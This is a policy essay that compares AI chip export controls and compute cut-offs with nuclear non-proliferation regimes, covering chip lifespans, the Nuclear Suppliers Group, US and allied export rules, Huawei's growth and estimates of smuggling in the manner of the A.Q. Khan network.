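A fissile material cut-off treaty would ban the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons. In 1995 Gerald Shannon, a Canadian ambassador, reported on a mandate for negotiating one at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. A working paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes three decades of preparatory work since then on definitions and scope, but the negotiations have made no progress.

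Disagreement over existing stocks is one of the main reasons that talks on a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons have been held up. According to NTI, an American non-profit organisation that works on nuclear security, some states want the treaty to limit existing stocks as well as future production, and Shannon's mandate for the talks lets them raise the matter. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so one member can stop the talks from starting. Pakistan has done so, according to Pacific Forum, because it considers a treaty that leaves old stocks alone discriminatory. In 2025 Pakistan called such a treaty "a non-starter" that would "perpetuate asymmetries".

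The figures make this objection easy to understand. A cut-off today would leave Russia with 88 tonnes of weapons plutonium for as long as it wanted to keep it, and Pakistan with less than one tonne. Pakistan worries most about India, which also has around 10 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium that IPFM doesn't count as directly available for weapons.

States with large stocks find it easy to stop producing. CISS (2026), a Pakistani research centre, reports that the American representative at a meeting complained that China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers without a moratorium. India and Pakistan are still producing, and analysts believe Israel is too. Pakistan's position has a drawback, because it objects to stocks that keep growing while there is no treaty.

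### How often chips break

An AI chip can break, become uneconomic to run, or become too slow for the largest training runs. Estimates of how often chips break differ widely. The American supercomputing centre that Avellar and Grunewald cite replaced about 0.45% of its chips a year, while a SpaceDaily report, citing a Meta study, puts the annual failure rate at 9%.

The two figures probably measure different things. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained its model Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. That rate would be about 17 interruptions a year per 100 chips. Meta attributed roughly half of them to the chips and their memory, which would produce the 9%. But technicians can often clear the fault and put the chip back to work, so an interruption doesn't mean the chip is dead.

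Temporary faults still matter for training, because the chips have to work in step and one fault can stop the whole job. The same paper cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every 30 minutes. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cover failures. Newer chips may also be more fragile in some ways. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that the H100 has memory errors 3.2 times as often as its predecessor, the A100.

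An owner who couldn't buy new chips would have to replace failed ones from its existing stock. Its largest training runs would suffer first, because a fault in one interrupts much more work than a fault while answering a customer's question, which takes only a few chips.

### The argument over accounting lives

Investors have argued for much of 2025 and 2026 about how long AI chips last, because companies spread a chip's cost over its expected useful life, and that estimate affects reported profits. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* reports that Meta added $2.6 billion to its 2025 earnings by lengthening the estimated lives of its servers and network equipment. Amazon shortened the estimated lives of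 some servers that year, according to the National Law Review.

Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, estimates that the largest technology companies will understate these costs by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He thinks a chip realistically lasts two or three years. Another sceptic, quoted in Fortune (2025), puts its economic life at one or two years, partly because Nvidia now releases new chips every year. Nvidia replies that its customers' estimates of four to six years reflect how long they actually use the chips. Epoch AI assumes a typical life of three to six years.

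Some evidence supports the longer lives. The blogger Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server, although Nvidia began selling that chip in 2020. Google says it has eight-year-old chips of its own design in full use. Both companies benefit if people believe these claims.

Rajgopal, an accounting professor, argues that old chips still working doesn't prove the accounts right, because a chip can be economically obsolete while it is still running. This is a good point about profits, but it makes the dispute less useful for chip controls, because a regulator cares what a chip can compute, and a chip that has lost most of its resale value computes as fast as it did when new. The short estimates of chip life also assume that the owner can buy something better. An owner who can't will keep the old chips running,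 so a cut-off that relies on chips having short economic lives would lengthen those lives.

If the sceptics are right, large owners depend more on new deliveries than their accounts suggest. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that when companies assume their chips will last too long, their reported costs stay artificially low for about three to six years, after which the cost of replacing the chips catches up with them.

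### Falling behind the frontier

Epoch AI has measured how long chip designs stay in use for the biggest training runs. It counted the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest when published. For the five designs it could assess from Nvidia's V100 (2017) onwards, the median was 3.9 years and the range 2.3 to 4.5. The true times are slightly shorter because developers publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it. A customer who buys a chip two years after its release may therefore get less than two years of use from it in the biggest training runs.

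Such chips keep doing other work. According to data from Epoch AI, the A100's generation accounted for 87% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips in late 2022 and 21% two years later. That generation's total computing power rose by about a tenth over those two years, but its share fell because Nvidia sold so many H100s.

### When deliveries stop

Suppose that the stock of chips has doubled every year, that each chip serves for exactly five years, and that deliveries then stop. For each chip delivered in the earliest of those five years, 2, 4, 8 and 16 arrived in the years that followed, making 31 in all. Three years later the three oldest groups, 7 chips altogether, have retired. The other 24, or 77%, are still running. The result depends heavily on how long chips last:

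| Years after deliveries stop | Still running, 3-year life | 5-year life | 6-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 97% | 98% |
| 2 | 57% | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 0% | 77% | 89% |
| 4 | 0% | 52% | 76% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The decline starts slowly because rapid growth keeps the stock young. Just over half the chips are less than a year old when deliveries stop. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it tripled every year and chips lasted five years, 89% would still be running three years after deliveries stopped. But if 9% of chips actually failed each year and nobody could replace them, the 77% would fall to about 58%.

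A shrinking stock of chips can still do a lot of computing. In the five-year example, the chips would perform about two and a half times as many operations after the cut-off as all AI chips had performed before it, if their owners kept them as busy as before. A cut-off would therefore be a poor response to a danger expected within a year or two.

It works much faster as a way of holding back one country. If other countries' stocks kept doubling, the excluded country's computing power relative to theirs would fall to about a tenth of its starting level in three years, almost entirely because of what the others bought.

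Because chips wear out and go out of date, controls on new supply matter far more for them than for fissile material. Governments can reduce the world's plutonium only by persuading its owners to give it up, but they could reduce the world's AI compute without removing any existing chips, by stopping deliveries and waiting about five years. Pakistan's complaint would apply at first, because the states that had bought the most chips would keep an advantage, but that advantage would end as those chips stopped being useful.

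Tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion in many modern nuclear warheads, does run out, because about 5.5% of it decays each year. In the late 1980s some American experts proposed that Washington and Moscow stop making it so that their arsenals would have to shrink, but the two governments never agreed to this. The United States did stop production in 1988 because of safety problems at its reactors, and it managed without making more until 2003, partly by reusing tritium from warheads it was retiring anyway. The owner of an ageing data centre could likewise strip some servers to repair others.

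### What old chips can still do

A country that already has a good model can run it on old chips, and the model's weights don't age. New chips run models more cheaply, and the gap is widening. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which use a model to carry out long tasks, grew 4.6 times in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times. That puts old chips at a commercial disadvantage, but a government that wants a model for its army or spies may accept higher electricity bills.

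Old chips also become more useful as software improves. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling by a factor of nearly three each year, the 77% of chips left after three years could produce results that would have taken roughly 20 times the original stock at the start. An excluded country would have to find or copy those better methods, and it would still be far behind anyone with new chips. But if the danger comes from AI reaching a fixed level of ability, cutting off new chips might do almost nothing to reduce it until the old ones stopped working.

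The supplier also has to keep its chips ahead of its rivals'. Old chips fall behind only while someone is selling better ones, and a cut-off fails if the buyer can get equivalent chips elsewhere. The gap is still wide. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. An international pause in chip development would narrow the gap, because the leaders' chips would stop improving while a country outside the agreement caught up.

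Finally, officials have to keep rewriting the rules. The 20% line for uranium dates from 1954 and still works, though imperfectly, because uranium doesn't improve. But American officials have redrawn their line for chips each time Nvidia designed one just below it. The change of April 2025 also blocked a version of an AMD chip made for China, which led AMD to record an $800 million charge. Late that year Nvidia received a licence to sell China the H200, a better chip than the H100, which the US had kept out of China since 2022. A fixed line soon covers ordinary chips, but if officials raise it as the best chips improve, buyers can stock up on chips that were among the best only a couple of years earlier and run them for another five.

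## Can chip-making countries control exports as nuclear suppliers do?

The countries that make AI chips and chipmaking machines would all have to refuse the same buyers, or a buyer refused by one could go to another. Nuclear exporters have tried to do this since 1975 through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments.

### How nuclear exporters refuse together

India's 1974 test showed that a state could import a reactor for peaceful purposes and use it to make bomb material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was little help, because neither India nor France, a major exporter, had joined it. Seven exporting countries, including France, the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. By 1977 the group had grown to fifteen and agreed on guidelines for nuclear sales.

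The guidelines came with a list of goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel, and equipment for enrichment and reprocessing plants. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG FAQ* explains that members call it the trigger list because transferring anything on it triggers safeguards. The buyer has to promise not to use the item in an explosive and let IAEA inspectors check it. But the early rules covered only the imported item, so a buyer could still run other plants without inspection. The members also failed to agree on rules for goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses.

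Iraq exploited the second gap by buying unlisted industrial equipment and using it to make listed items. In April 1992 the members, by then 27 countries, met in Warsaw and agreed on a second list for dual-use goods, including machine tools and lasers. This list has 67 categories, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The members closed the first gap at the same meeting by making full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. Since then, a state not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state can buy trigger-list goods only if all its nuclear material is under IAEA inspection, wherever it came from. The members exempted contracts signed before 3 April 1992 and supplies that an existing reactor needs to run safely.

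Each government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group decides on licences under its own law. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a member that refuses a sale tells the others, so that they can turn down the same buyer. Without this rule against undercutting, a cautious government would just lose the order to a competitor. Since 1994 members have also been supposed to refuse a buyer they suspect of wanting weapons, even if it has signed every relevant treaty. The group changes its guidelines and admits new members by consensus.

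### Two exceptions

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had formed in response to India's first nuclear test, exempted India from the full-scope rule. The United States had pushed for the exemption as part of a nuclear agreement with New Delhi. The exemption let the group's members sell India reactors while India kept its nuclear weapons. India promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and to open its civil reactors to inspectors, but it kept its military plants closed to them and didn't join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India then applied to join the group, and China has used the consensus rule to keep it out.

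Pakistan got its exception without a vote. It doesn't accept full-scope safeguards, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule bars members from selling it reactors. When China joined the group in 2004, it had already contracted to build two reactors at Chashma, which the rules allowed. It later started two more there and two near Karachi, saying that its older agreements with Pakistan covered them. Other members objected but could do nothing more, because the group isn't based on a treaty and, as NTI notes, has no formal way to enforce its guidelines. IAEA inspectors do visit the Chinese-built reactors, so Pakistan mainly gains electricity, and perhaps frees up domestic uranium for other uses.

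In both cases, a powerful member cared more about having an ally or a customer than about upholding the rule. Such cases are rare, though. NTI reports that members otherwise insist on full-scope safeguards, although nobody can force them to.

### Would the same conditions hold for chips?

Exports are easier to control when there are few sellers, and advanced chips depend on fewer suppliers than nuclear goods do. Sastry and colleagues count 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use nuclear item, while only one company makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. They also report that those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and that TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced classes of chips in 2020. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could therefore control nearly all of the supply.

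The Nuclear Suppliers Group, however, includes the countries that could most easily undermine it. The Soviet Union was a founder, and China is a member, though it interprets the rules loosely. With chips, by contrast, China is the main country that suppliers want to refuse, and it is building its own industry, which could one day sell to other countries they refuse.

Washington and Moscow could join the same nuclear suppliers' group because both feared any new nuclear state. Chip-making countries have no such common fear. American officials mostly worry about China's army and its place in the AI race, while the Dutch government worries more about its largest technology company. American policy has also wavered. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, once defended selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product as a way to keep China dependent on American technology. In November 2026 President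 Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on a firm suspected of diverting chips to avoid upsetting relations with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

Nuclear suppliers have usually lost little business by refusing sales. NTI says that few members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have ever been turned down, and that nearly all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes, which were seldom large customers. India was the exception, with plans for many new reactors, and it received an exemption. China, by contrast, is one of the biggest customers for chipmaking machines. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that Chinese firms accounted for 40% of ASML's equipment sales in 2024. China's share of the company's revenue in the first nine months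 of 2026 was still 19%, and it was higher for Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

Finally, nuclear suppliers can apply the same condition to every buyer. Any country that opens all its nuclear sites to inspectors becomes eligible, and most have done so. Chips have no equivalent inspectorate, so suppliers refuse buyers by nationality. A Chinese company can't do anything to qualify for the best American chips, so it has no reason to accept monitoring in the hope of getting them.

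Chips therefore meet only the first of these conditions, a small number of sellers. Having few sellers still allows a different kind of control, in which one government with enough leverage makes the others follow.

### Washington goes first

On 7 October 2022 the United States, acting alone, restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips, under a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later revised. Mondaq's *Japan And The Netherlands Agree To New Restrictions On Exports* notes that the rule went beyond any internationally agreed restriction. The 2022 rule also widened the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software,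 so the United States could, without Taiwan's agreement, stop TSMC from making certain chips for Chinese customers.

The United States had less control over Dutch and Japanese machine makers, and without their cooperation its equipment ban would have shifted orders from American firms to these rivals. After months of talks, the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed on 27 January 2023 to impose their own limits. They published no joint text, reportedly because they feared Chinese retaliation. Each government wrote its own rules, and Japan's don't name China.

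The Dutch announced their export controls on 8 March. ASML had been unable to ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, and the new measures also required licences for its most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation below. Japan's rules took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September, nearly a year after the American rule. Chinese companies used the delay, and the gaps that remained in the rules afterwards, to stock up. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that their factories' stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340.

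The United States, the Netherlands and Japan still don't restrict the same things. American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron still may, including machines they can no longer sell there. The nuclear suppliers' rule against undercutting is meant to keep one country from supplying what another has refused, but the chip suppliers never agreed to such a rule.

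The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would pressure US allies to match American export controls. It would ban sales of DUV immersion machines to anyone in China, along with sales and servicing for five named Chinese companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, Washington would first try to negotiate equal controls with its allies, then extend its own rules to their companies if the talks failed. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has responded that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. The European Commission also wants the bill scrapped. In early December 2026 Congress was about to decide whether to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes.

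### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement couldn't do it

Countries already have an international body for controlling dual-use technology, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996. Its 42 members keep common lists of weapons and of goods with military uses, including electronics. TechHQ's *Netherlands joins US in restricting chip making kit sales* (2023) reports that the Dutch government said in March 2023 that it would press for chip equipment controls within the arrangement.

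Chip-making countries were never likely to control exports to China through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Wassenaar adds items to its control lists by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block any addition. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, isn't a member. The founding document states that the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states, which rules out a policy aimed at China. Members tell one another about some of the sales they refuse, but a member can still make a sale that another has refused. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several members have adopted parallel technology controls under their national laws because they couldn't get them through Wassenaar.

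The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, a committee that would have been better suited to controlling chip exports. The United States and its allies used COCOM during the Cold War to restrict technology sales to the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. It closed in 1994 because the Soviet bloc no longer existed. COCOM is a closer precedent for chip controls than the Nuclear Suppliers Group because it was also an alliance withholding technology from a rival. But its members relied on American troops to defend them against the Soviet Union and traded little with it, whereas the Netherlands and Japan trade a great deal with China.

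### The AI Diffusion Rule

Chips barred from one country can reach it through others, so in January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control exports worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import AI chips more or less freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained barred from importing them. Each country in the middle tier, which included most of the world, could import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100 chips through 2027, with more available to companies that met American security standards. Small orders, such as those from universities, needed no licence. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

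The 2025 US rule on chip exports was the closest yet to a nuclear-style supply regime, because buyers in its middle tier could get more chips by accepting conditions, but only one government was behind it. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes Nvidia calling the rule "unprecedented and misguided". Countries in the middle tier, including several members of the European Union, resented being placed there. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced it wouldn't enforce it.

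The Nuclear Suppliers Group took 17 years to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, and has kept that condition for more than 30 years with one formal exemption. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months. A single government can write a worldwide rule much faster than a group that needs consensus, but its next president can drop the rule just as fast. This is partly why supporters of the MATCH Act want controls in statute.

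### What replaced it

At first, the United States set the terms of large chip exports through individual deals. It discussed letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips a year, and the talks focused on where the chips would be, who would run them and what the buyer would owe in return. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that such deals should be treated less like ordinary export licences and more like the nuclear cooperation agreements that the United States requires before it sells a country a reactor. Since new American rules in July 2026, most licence applications for chips going to the Emirates have started with a presumption of approval.

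Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has let officials consider sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, where they had previously presumed they would refuse. The exporter must show that American customers won't have to wait for their orders, and may ship to China at most half as many of the chips as it has shipped in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. A buyer could meet these conditions, but they mostly protect American supply, and nobody inspects what the chips compute.

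The opening had little effect, because Beijing had turned against the purchases. World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*, a Chinese-language summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says that regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips and that senior officials found Lutnick's "fourth best" remark insulting. Nvidia's chief executive confirmed in 2026 that the company's share of China's AI processor market had fallen to zero.

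Chinese companies can still rent computing abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). On 16 November 2026 Washington issued a rule to limit this. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant volumes" of computing to companies from China and other restricted countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

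At the utilisation typical of large training runs, 760 H100s would need about ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the rule covers far more than the training of leading models. It exempts computing for systems that recommend products or posts if the supplier files the required information. If a foreign data centre won't tell its supplier who its customers are, the rule presumes that the supplier knew it needed a licence. Access to chips therefore depends on the buyer's openness, much as access to reactors depends on safeguards, although a company rather than an international inspector checks the customer list.

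### Does refusal build the rival?

AI Frontiers argues that export controls encourage substitution, because every refused order is a potential sale for a local producer. This is the most serious objection to a chip cartel. If it is right, the suppliers lose money immediately and eventually lose their control over the market.

Huawei's sales seem to support this. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the company expects to earn that much from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, all of which used to buy from Nvidia. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, which helped to address the shortage of software written for them.

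American officials have also underestimated how many chips Huawei could make. In mid-2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said Huawei would produce at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. World Journal puts Huawei's 2026 shipments at about 1.5 million, twice the 2025 total, which implies about 750,000 in 2025. The gap is wide, though the two figures may not count the same chips, since Huawei also sells weaker models and may have drawn on stockpiled parts.

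The total is still small in computing power. Nvidia's best chip is about four times as powerful as Huawei's best, so Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to at most 375,000 of Nvidia's. The whole industry shipped more than 10 million high-end AI chips in 2025. Huawei's expected $12 billion for the year is about what Nvidia's data-centre business takes in every ten days. The research firm Bernstein estimates that China's AI computing power in 2025 was 14% of America's.

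The quality and quantity of China's advanced chips are both limited mainly by its chipmaking machines. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes with deep ultraviolet ones, which is slow and ruins many chips. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC needs twice as many wafers for the same output. A Bernstein analyst says Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. China plans to raise its output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, but analysts think building its own extreme ultraviolet machines will take at least ten years.

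The evidence therefore supports the objection to controls on chips more than the objection to controls on chip-making machines. Huawei gained its customers because of the controls on chips, but the controls on machines keep it from serving them properly. Nuclear suppliers drew a similar distinction early on, agreeing to be especially cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants while remaining willing to sell fuel and reactors. The January 2026 rule moved American policy in that direction, but too late to change Beijing's mind. A Chinese vice-premier had reportedly already called companies traitors for refusing domestic chips.

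Controls on chipmaking machines also lead to substitutes, but more slowly. Chinese toolmakers' share of sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, well before the controls. Hindustan Times adds that sales to China help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. It also warns that a ban on most DUV machines would hurt industries outside AI, such as cars and consumer electronics, because China needs new machines to expand production of the older chips they use.

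The importance of the objection depends on how long suppliers need the controls to work. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that Chinese AI chips are only two years behind American ones, and expects the shortage of manufacturing capacity to ease considerably after about five years. He has an interest in sounding confident, but if he is roughly right, controls would provide most of their advantage before the early 2030s. That matters a lot to someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years and very little to someone who expects it in 2050.

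Canada and the United States stopped supplying India's nuclear programme after 1974, so India developed its own reactors and fuel. In the 1980s it planned to have 10 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but it reached less than 3. By 2008 its reactors were running at around half capacity for lack of uranium. Yet India tested weapons again in 1998 and kept its weapons programme supplied. The suppliers' refusal severely limited India's civil nuclear industry but did far less to its weapons programme, because a government decides who gets scarce supplies. China's leaders could make the same choice with scarce chips, giving a military or national AI project priority over ordinary companies.

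## What does the A.Q. Khan network show about smuggling and leaked know-how?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group sets rules for governments, but one engineer and his business contacts caused the most damaging known leak of enrichment technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. He later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Chip controls can fail in the same ways, when smugglers move finished chips or when manufacturing knowledge leaks. Unlike nuclear controls, they can also fail when somebody copies a trained model.

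### How Pakistan got its centrifuges

In May 1972 Khan joined a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the enrichment company founded by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, without official clearance but with his employer's consent. Four months after India's 1974 nuclear test, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Late that year, he had 16 days of unsupervised access to the designs of two advanced German centrifuges, which he was supposed to translate into Dutch.

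*Part 1* (2021), a blog post about a British government file on the affair, blames Dutch security as much as Khan. A misunderstanding gave him access to secret Urenco documents, although all three Urenco governments should have had to approve access for a foreigner. He took papers home to translate with his wife's help. The post points out that security clearances weren't designed to stop nuclear technology from spreading, and that officials may not yet have seen Pakistan as a risk.

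Dutch officials became suspicious, and Khan's employer moved him off centrifuge work in October 1975. In December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978 and had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s. According to Laufer, American intelligence officials wanted to keep watching Khan, so they twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him.

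### From buyer to seller

Khan's suppliers could also serve other customers. Iran reportedly received more than 2,000 centrifuge components and sub-assemblies by 1995, and North Korea is believed to have received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. Libya wanted a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges, and Khan's network sent it uranium gas and a weapon design. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, estimates that the plant needed about a million parts. A factory in Malaysia machined many of them.

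On 4 October 2003 the BBC China, a German-flagged ship bound for Libya, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy, where American and Italian officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. The seizure relied on years of intelligence work. Montgomery writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and that they tracked the seized parts from the factory. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. The Pakistani government says Khan acted alone, but Laufer notes that military officers travelled with him to North Korea.

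The suppliers' controls missed these sales because each one looked like an ordinary export to a permitted country. Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* describes how the network sent controlled goods under false papers to countries with weak export laws, then secretly shipped them on. The managers of the Malaysian factory said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia wasn't in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the network also had links to suppliers in two member countries, Switzerland and South Korea.

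### Resolution 1540

The Non-Proliferation Treaty binds states, so a private seller could exploit any country whose own laws were weak. The UN Security Council tried to close this gap on 28 April 2004 with *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which requires every state to adopt and enforce laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to private groups, and to set up domestic controls. It applies even to states that never signed the treaty, such as Pakistan.

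The resolution leaves each state to write its own laws. A committee reports on states' progress, and its mandate runs until November 2032, according to the UN disarmament office's page *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Diplomats have complained that political deadlock has delayed the committee's work and the appointment of its experts.

Chip controls have no equivalent to Resolution 1540, and probably won't get one. The Security Council adopted the resolution unanimously because none of its members wanted private groups to have nuclear weapons. China, the main target of the chip controls, could veto a similar resolution on chips. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal inside China, so only the exporting and transit countries have a reason to enforce the rules.

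### Smuggled chips

Alleged chip smugglers have used much the same method as Khan's network. In October 2026 American officials arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company. As Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports, prosecutors say that he told manufacturers his servers were going to customers in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, which didn't need a licence, and then had them forwarded to China. The main public cases vary widely in size:

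| Case | Allegation | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers, 2024–25 | $2.5 billion sold to a front company, with at least $510 million reaching China | One guilty plea; the company's co-founder pleads not guilty |
| Greg Lui, 2023–24 | More than $300 million | Awaiting trial |
| Taiwan | 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, 74 of which entered China | Nine people charged in August 2026 |
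| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | About 50,000 processors missing from its data centres | Press reports |

In the first case, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors replica servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) notes that prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia. The Taiwanese case is closest to Khan's in that it involves an insider. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors call a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", and that he is the first Nvidia employee known to face such charges.

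The best estimate of the total comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 159,000 of that arrived in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. (These are the midpoints of separate estimates, so they don't add up exactly.)

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the public allegations, which come to almost 300,000 H100s, and adjusted for false claims, shipments that never arrived and smuggling that nobody noticed. Its central guess is that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of the total, but the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. This method gives about 530,000. Epoch AI then estimated how many dealers were selling smuggled chips inside China and how many chips each one sold, which gives about 700,000.

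Other estimates are a little lower. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, and the analyst Aqib Zakaria later extended its work to estimate 452,000 H100s for both years. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Trade records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per unit of computing power in the Super Micro case, the difference would buy the equivalent of about 180,000 H100s.

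These figures end in 2025. Epoch AI says it is unclear what happens next because American rules have loosened on paper and prosecutors have broken up several large smuggling operations. The November 2026 licensing rule now also covers Malaysia and Singapore.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips account for about 3% of the world's AI compute. The same share of the world's highly enriched uranium would be about 37 tonnes, enough for more than 1,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Chip controls can still work after losses that would make nuclear controls fail, because dangerous training takes tens of thousands of chips and many smuggled chips end up with scattered buyers. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

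But the smuggled chips matter much more to China than to the world. They made up roughly a third of China's AI compute, increasing it by about half. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, estimates China's total compute at 2.8 million H100s. The controls therefore left China far behind the United States, but with considerably more computing power than they were meant to allow.

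Smuggled chips are also more useful on arrival than most of what Khan sold. Libya needed its million parts to fit together, and much of its equipment was barely unpacked. A smuggled AI server works once someone plugs it in, and each one adds some computing power even if customs officers seize the next.

### Why the designs weren't enough

The designs Khan stole saved Pakistan less work than one might expect. Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, writes that Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it and that his plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They also left out the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials or dimensions. This is tacit knowledge, the part of a skill people learn by doing and can't fully write down. Pakistan spent six years on its centrifuge, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simpler machines themselves.

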